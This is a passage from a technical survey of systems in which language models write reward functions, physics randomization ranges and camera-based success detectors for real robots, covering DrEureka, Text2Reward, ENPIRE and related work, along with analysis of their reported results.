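Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, extended Eureka to physical robots. They look for a reward function R and a distribution T of physical conditions, such as friction and mass, to train under:

(T*, R*) ∈ argmax F_robot(A(T, R)).

As before, A trains a policy in simulation. F_robot is the policy's score on the physical robot. The search cannot compute F_robot, so Eureka can only select rewards by the policy's score in simulation, and the two scores may differ.

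They disagreed badly for the Go1, a small four-legged robot that had to run at 2 m/s. Given only that instruction, Eureka's search with GPT-4 ended with

r = e^(−(v−2)²/2) − 0.25‖Δa‖ − 0.25‖ω‖

where v is the forward speed, Δa the change in the action since the last step and ω the body's rotation rate. The simulated robot ran at 1.83 m/s but dragged its hip and three of its feet along the ground. The physical robot fell on its face at the starting line, for a forward speed of 0.0 m/s.

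DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the prompt. For the Go1, it says that the policy will run on a real robot, that the torso should stay level and about 0.34 m above the ground, and that the legs should move smoothly and stay within their joint limits. GPT-4 then wrote

r = e^(−|v−2|) · e^(−5|h−0.34|) · e^(−5g) · L · e^(−0.1‖Δa‖).

Here h is the torso's height and g measures its tilt. L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, the robot can't make up for a bad posture by running faster. A torso 10 cm too low reduces the reward by 39%, and a tilt of 10° reduces it by 58%. The plain Eureka reward doesn't penalize either posture.

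This policy was slower in simulation, at 1.70 m/s, but it ran at 1.21 m/s on the robot. Both policies trained without varied physics, so the difference comes from the reward. Choosing between them by simulated speed would have selected the policy that fell over. The evidence covers only one final reward per prompt, though Ma and colleagues trained policies with three random seeds.

The safety instruction also includes many human design choices. A person supplied the torso height and named most of the quantities that became reward terms, while GPT-4 wrote the code and balanced the terms. For a task with a yoga ball, the prompt included a suggested weight of about 0.00001 for any term based on motor torque, though the final reward has no such term.

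### Finding physical conditions the policy can tolerate

Nobody knows the exact friction of every floor the robot will run on. Domain randomization therefore draws friction, mass and other quantities at random during training, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of values. The range may not include the real floor if it is too narrow, but if it is too wide, the policy may learn to move too cautiously or learn nothing at all.

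DrEureka finds rough limits for each quantity by testing the policy it has already trained. It changes one quantity at a time, leaves the others at their defaults, and runs the policy in simulation. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become the limits. The tests need no new training and can run in parallel.

GPT-4 then receives the limits, a description of the task, and instructions to choose which quantities to randomize and over what ranges. The instructions include a warning that more randomization makes learning harder. GPT-4 writes 16 configurations. The table shows part of one, in the simulator's units.

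| Quantity | Values tested | Values the policy tolerated | GPT-4's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (multiplier) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The tests removed absurd values, such as a change in gravity large enough to make the robot float. But they didn't narrow the range for friction, because the policy succeeded at both ends of it. GPT-4 narrowed that range using general knowledge, explaining that its narrower range covers surfaces like tiles, grass and dirt. It also chose a small range for gravity, to imitate slight slopes.

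Changing one quantity at a time can miss dangerous combinations. A robot that can carry extra mass on a normal floor and run unloaded on a slippery one may still fall when it carries the extra mass on the slippery floor. The limits also describe what the policy can handle in simulation, not the conditions the robot will encounter.

### Trials on the Go1

Ma and colleagues measured each policy's speed and distance on a 5-metre indoor track.

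| Reward | Randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Eureka | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Written by people | Written by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Written by people | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Everything the policy tolerated | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | Random ranges within the limits | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, without the limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |
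| DrEureka | GPT-4, with the limits (average of 16) | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, with the limits (best of 16) | 1.83 | 5.00 |

Without the limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved in a jerky, dangerous way, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection. These 15 count as 0 m/s, so the remaining policy must have run at about 1.4 m/s. Within the limits, GPT-4's choices worked much better than random ones.

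The average of 1.66 m/s is fairer to compare with the human design's 1.32 m/s than the best policy's speed is, because the trials on the robot determined which of the 16 policies was best. The lead is still encouraging, but the human design's results varied a lot (standard deviation 0.44 m/s), and its reward was designed for a policy that runs at many speeds, not only 2 m/s.

Two conventional search methods refined their ranges through trials on the real robot. Starting from the same limits, they reached 1.46 and 1.28 m/s and took 10 and 20 hours, compared with 3 hours for DrEureka. DrEureka doesn't test unfinished policies on the robot, but someone still has to try all 16 final ones. Each policy trains under different physical conditions, so their scores in simulation can't be compared, and Ma and colleagues have no method for predicting which will work best.

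### A cube and a yoga ball

The second robot was a four-fingered hand that had 20 seconds to turn a cube in its palm as far as possible. The average DrEureka policy turned it by 4.67 radians and the best by 9.39, about one and a half turns. The policy from the human design turned it by 3.24 radians but never dropped it, while the average DrEureka policy held it for 16.3 seconds.

The prompt specified a rotation speed of about 0.25 radians per second because the simulator sometimes reported wildly high speeds. Ma and colleagues write that the policy gets no explicit reward for going faster, but the printed code gives a reward of 0.25 at the specified speed and 0.47 at twice that speed. The fitness function does stop increasing at 0.25.

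In the last task, the Go1 had to balance on a yoga ball. The simulator could only represent the ball as a rigid object, so the prompt described the real one as hollow, bouncy and soft. GPT-4 gave wide ranges for the ball's friction and bounciness. In the lab, the robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds, with a person holding a horizontal leash. Outdoors, with limits on its speed, it stayed on for over four minutes. These times have no baseline because no earlier reward existed for this task.

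### Systems that followed DrEureka

*DexSim2Real* (2026) uses images to set the randomization ranges. A vision-language model rates how realistic the simulated scenes look, and an optimizer adjusts the ranges based on those ratings. This suits policies that rely on cameras, but an image gives little information about friction or motor strength.

Few systems that write rewards also write physics ranges, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots and other physical systems. HARBOR does both, and its agents also write the simulated task and the training scripts. In ten real-robot trials on each of four tasks, policies trained in any of three simulators succeeded four to nine times, while those trained in a fourth, MJLab, succeeded at most twice. Most of the MJLab policies were already weak in simulation.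 HARBOR's developers attribute this to the agents' difficulty in finding physics settings that gave stable control. The same weakness that randomization has to overcome can therefore also prevent a policy from learning in simulation.

RoboCoach also revises other parts of the training code, such as the network size and the variation it adds to images. Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 68% on four real-robot tasks, compared with 51% for reference policies with similar budgets.

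### Locating a cube with a camera

The Go1 can run without knowing where any object is, but an arm that lifts a cube usually needs the cube's position. The simulator gave Text2Reward's policies this position directly. Xie and colleagues tested two of these policies on a physical Franka Panda, the same type of arm as in the simulation. One had to pick up a cube and move it to a given position, and the other had to stack one cube on another.

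The physical robot uses estimates of each cube's position and orientation in place of the simulator's exact values. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images, marks the pixels that belong to each cube. A depth camera measures the distance to each of these pixels, which turns the outline into a cloud of points in space. Software then estimates the cube's position and orientation from these points and passes them to the policy.

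The point cloud is incomplete because the camera sees only the near sides of the cube. A camera directly above a 4 cm cube, for example, sees only the top face, which is 2 cm above the cube's centre. Averaging the points would place the centre 2 cm too high, so the estimate has to take the cube's shape into account.

The reward code stayed the same because the robot didn't use it. Xie and colleagues write that the transfer needed only minor calibration and some random noise. They present images and videos of both tasks but no success rate, so the test shows that the transfer is possible without measuring how reliable it is.

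*CaP-X* (2026) reports results on similar tasks with a different kind of system. It trains a small language model to write programs that control an arm, and computes the training rewards from the simulator's exact state. With estimated positions, a correct program could fail because of a perception error and earn no reward. Using exact values in training did not prevent the programs from working with estimates later. On a real Franka arm, where the programs had to rely on perception, the model succeeded in 84% of attempts at lifting a cube and 76% at stacking one.

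### Building a reward from cameras

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the robots themselves, so they couldn't use a simulator to check whether an attempt had succeeded. They compared three coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and revise programs: OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), Anthropic's Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.6). The agents first built the reward and a routine that resets the scene after each attempt, then used both to improve the policies.

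One of the rewards detects whether a zip tie is fastened, meaning that the strap passes through the head. People recorded and labeled a few minutes of successes and failures. They also set targets for precision (the share of reported successes that are real), recall (the share of real successes that the detector reports) and speed. The agent could study the detector's mistakes on the test examples, but it could not train on those examples or change how the score was calculated. These restrictions prevent the simplest forms of cheating, but the test still isn't fully independent, because an agent that keeps fixing the detector's mistakes can fit it to those particular examples.

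The agent used SAM3, a newer model from the Segment Anything family, to find the head and the strap. It tried different text prompts for the two parts, cropped the images and adjusted the depth limits to exclude the background. To get each verdict within the 150-millisecond limit, it converted the model to a faster format and processed several objects at once. The policy issues 30 commands per second, so it still sends four or five before a verdict arrives.

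The finished detector uses a camera above the table and another on the wrist of the right arm. From above, a strap lying across the head can look as if it passes through the head. The program therefore checks each view separately to see whether the strap passes through the head by more than a fixed length. It then combines the two results into a reward of 0 or 1, as NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page shows.

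The second view is meant to prevent false positives, which suggests that both cameras must detect success before an attempt counts as one. Suppose each camera wrongly accepts 10% of failures and correctly accepts 95% of successes. If their errors are independent, requiring both to accept lowers the false positive rate to 1% and still recognizes about 90% of successes. The benefit would be smaller if the same bent strap fooled both cameras.

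Xiao and colleagues report that the detector met the time limit, but they give only targets for precision and recall, not measured results. This gap is important because judging physical tasks from images is hard. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 detectors based on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on FailBench, where guessing would give 0.5. A detector built for a single task and camera setup should do better than a general one, but without a measurement we don't know how much better.

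### Adding position and force

In another task, the robot has to push a pin into a hole 4 mm wide. A camera may show the pin above the hole but not how far it has gone in, especially when the gripper blocks the view. The agent's reward therefore combines three kinds of evidence: whether the pin's tip lines up with the hole in the image, how low the gripper is, and how much force the arm's motors register. The gripper's height alone wouldn't be enough, because the pin could have slipped upwards between the fingers.

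Force readings have also helped robots in other work. Li and colleagues describe FORCA, in which a language model writes programs that control a robot arm. With force readings, the programs opened a drawer and turned a door handle in all ten trials of each task. Without the readings, they opened the drawer in four trials and turned the handle in one.

These rewards are sparse, so Xiao and colleagues make early successes more likely by resetting the robot to the start of the hardest part of the task. In pin insertion, each attempt begins with the pin already in the gripper above the hole. The training software can also add demonstrations from a person who steers the robot.

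The robot's safety limits are separate from the reward. If the arm leaves a permitted region, the attempt ends immediately as a failure. The controller also limits the gripper's force, so the robot stalls instead of breaking something when a pin is misaligned. In Assistax, by contrast, the policy that hit the patient's arm lost only a little reward.

### What the 99% success rate measures

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on tasks that include inserting pins, cutting a zip tie and pushing a T-shaped block to a target. They count an attempt as successful if the robot completes the task within eight tries, so its success rate on the first try could be lower. If the tries were independent, a policy with a 44% chance of success on each try would succeed within eight tries 99% of the time. The tries aren't independent, because the robot can see what went wrong and adjust, and Xiao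 and colleagues argue that this ability to recover matters in practice.

For pin insertion, the agents also had to meet a demanding target of 50 successes in a row. However, the same automatic check determines both the reward and the success rate that the agents try to raise. If it accepts a badly inserted pin, the policy is rewarded for the error and the reported success rate goes up.

Success in simulation again did not reliably predict success on the physical robot. All three coding agents wrote control programs that solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two of the agents failed on the physical version, where friction and the robot's behavior varied between trials. With eight robots and eight agents, pin insertion reached a near-perfect success rate in about 40 minutes, compared with more than an hour and a half with one robot. However, the larger team used disproportionately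 more language-model computation, and each robot spent more time idle.

### The remaining human work

Before the agents can work alone, people have to build the robot stations, describe the task, record and label examples, and set the targets for the detector. They also give feedback on the safety limits, the automatic check and the reset routine. Xiao and colleagues treat this as a one-time effort, which is reasonable when the robots attempt one task thousands of times. A new task needs at least new examples and a new reset routine, and some resets are difficult tasks themselves. To insert a graphics card again, for example, the robot first has to pull it out of its socket without damaging it.

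Qin and colleagues describe other systems that prepare a reward from recordings. Demo2Reward, like the zip-tie detector, starts from labeled examples, but it uses them to improve the prompt of a vision-language model, which then supplies the reward. D&A uses one component to describe what moved in a video, without being given the task, and another to compare that description with the instruction. This separation should make the instruction less likely to bias the system toward reporting success.

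Real2Worlds2Real does more of the learning in simulation. Its agent examines failed simulated runs and decides whether to revise the reward or collect more demonstrations. Its developers, Qin and colleagues, compared it with ENPIRE on four real-robot tasks, giving both systems the same simulated environments and 60 real demonstrations per task. They reported that Real2Worlds2Real had the higher success rate on all four. The test conditions may have favored it, since ENPIRE's main advantage is learning from attempts on the robot without a simulator.
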